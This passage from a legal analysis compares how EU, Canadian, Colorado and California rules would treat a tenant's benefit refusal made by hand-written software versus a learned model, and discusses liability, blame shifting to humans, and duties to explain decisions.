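Opacity depends partly on who holds the records, as the Horizon case showed. A rule that helps claimants only against AI would not have helped the subpostmasters. The Product Liability Directive's approach covers both AI and conventional software because it looks at how hard the case is to prove. It is less predictable for manufacturers, who can't be sure in advance when a court will presume a defect.

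Some duties, such as checking training data, make sense only for systems that learn. The AI Act's detailed requirements for training data, for example, apply only to systems that train models on data. Lawmakers can therefore write rules about the feature that creates the problem, such as learning from past cases or changing after delivery, without using "AI" as a stand-in for it. People may still argue over how to define the feature, but a vendor can more easily say whether it trained a model on data than whether its product "infers how to generate outputs".

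### One refusal, two kinds of software

Suppose in one version of the tenant's case, a programmer wrote a rule that counts a one-off payment as monthly income. In another, the system learned from past decisions that applicants with irregular payments often turned out to be ineligible. The refusal, the supervisor's approval and the unpaid rent are the same in both. The table shows how each law would treat the two versions, assuming it covers the city.

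| Law | Hand-written rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably no duties | High-risk duties for vendor and city, once they start |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies if the supervisor's approval was a formality | Same |
| Canada's directive | Applies if the rule replaced someone's judgement, but not if legislation spelled it out | Applies |
| Colorado's law | Probably applies, unless the software counts as a calculator or does only narrow data processing | Applies |
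| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers the software, but not lost money | Same, perhaps with easier proof |
| California's AB 316 | No effect | City can't argue that the AI acted by itself |

The assumption that the city is covered may not hold. Canada's directive does not bind cities, and Colorado's law defines a deployer as a person "doing business" in the state, which may or may not include a city that pays out benefits.

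The AI Act draws the sharpest distinction between the two versions, though the tenant's loss is the same. Whether Canada's directive applies to the hand-written rules depends on where the income rule came from. If a regulation said exactly which payments count as income, the software would only be carrying out a calculation. If the programmer had to decide how to treat one-off payments, the software would contain somebody's judgement and the directive would apply. This distinction is sensible because the mistake was in the programmer's decision, which someone should have reviewed.

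The tenant most needs somebody to look at her payslips. Colorado's law would entitle her to ask for that in both versions, if it covers the city. Canada's directive would give her an explanation and information about how to appeal, and the AI Act would give her an explanation only if the system had learned. None of the three entitles her to compensation. The GDPR does if the city's breach of it caused her loss, and she may also have a claim for the unpaid benefit under ordinary administrative law.

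If the learned model marked her down for being a single mother, she might have a discrimination claim, and Colorado's law would divide the fault between the city and the vendor. A programmer could write the same prejudice into a rule by hand, and the law would treat it the same way, though the prejudice would be harder to find in the model.

The label "AI" does not decide the result under any of these laws. A vendor's other descriptions of its product can matter more. Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends, and in Colorado a developer's liability depends on the uses it advertised. A vendor that sells the same model as a general "document assistant" may leave the city with more of the responsibility.

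### Which rules answer a bias found in experiments?

Some of these rules address errors in blame that researchers have observed. The best example is a proposal by Nguyen and colleagues to counter blame leakage by making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable. This would not protect a victim to whom jurors had shifted the fault. It would also bring back the problem of definition, because a defendant could deny that its system was generative AI. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by requiring a company to answer for whatever its software does, as an employer does for a clerk, and by having judges tell jurors about this rule. Nobody has tested whether jurors would follow that instruction.

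Colorado's definition of human review and Canada's choice of a senior official both work against the tendency to blame the nearest human. Elish's few cases and Avery's small experiments provide moderate evidence for that tendency. But both rules make sense even if people have no such bias, because a reviewer with no time and no evidence cannot catch mistakes.

AB 316 has less support from experiments, because it assumes that a defendant could benefit from blaming an autonomous machine, and the evidence for that is mixed. The better argument for AB 316 is the principle that a defendant who chose to use a machine shouldn't be able to blame it, whether or not jurors would be persuaded.

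Rules on disclosure and the burden of proof address an imbalance in information, which the Horizon case shows more clearly than any vignette could. The AI Act's high-risk duties aim to prevent errors, so their value depends on whether they reduce wrongful refusals, not on whom the public blames. Duties to explain decisions help people challenge them. A tenant who learns that the city counted a one-off payment as monthly income knows what to dispute. This use doesn't depend on explanations changing blame, and in the experiments by Lima and colleagues, an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed anyone.
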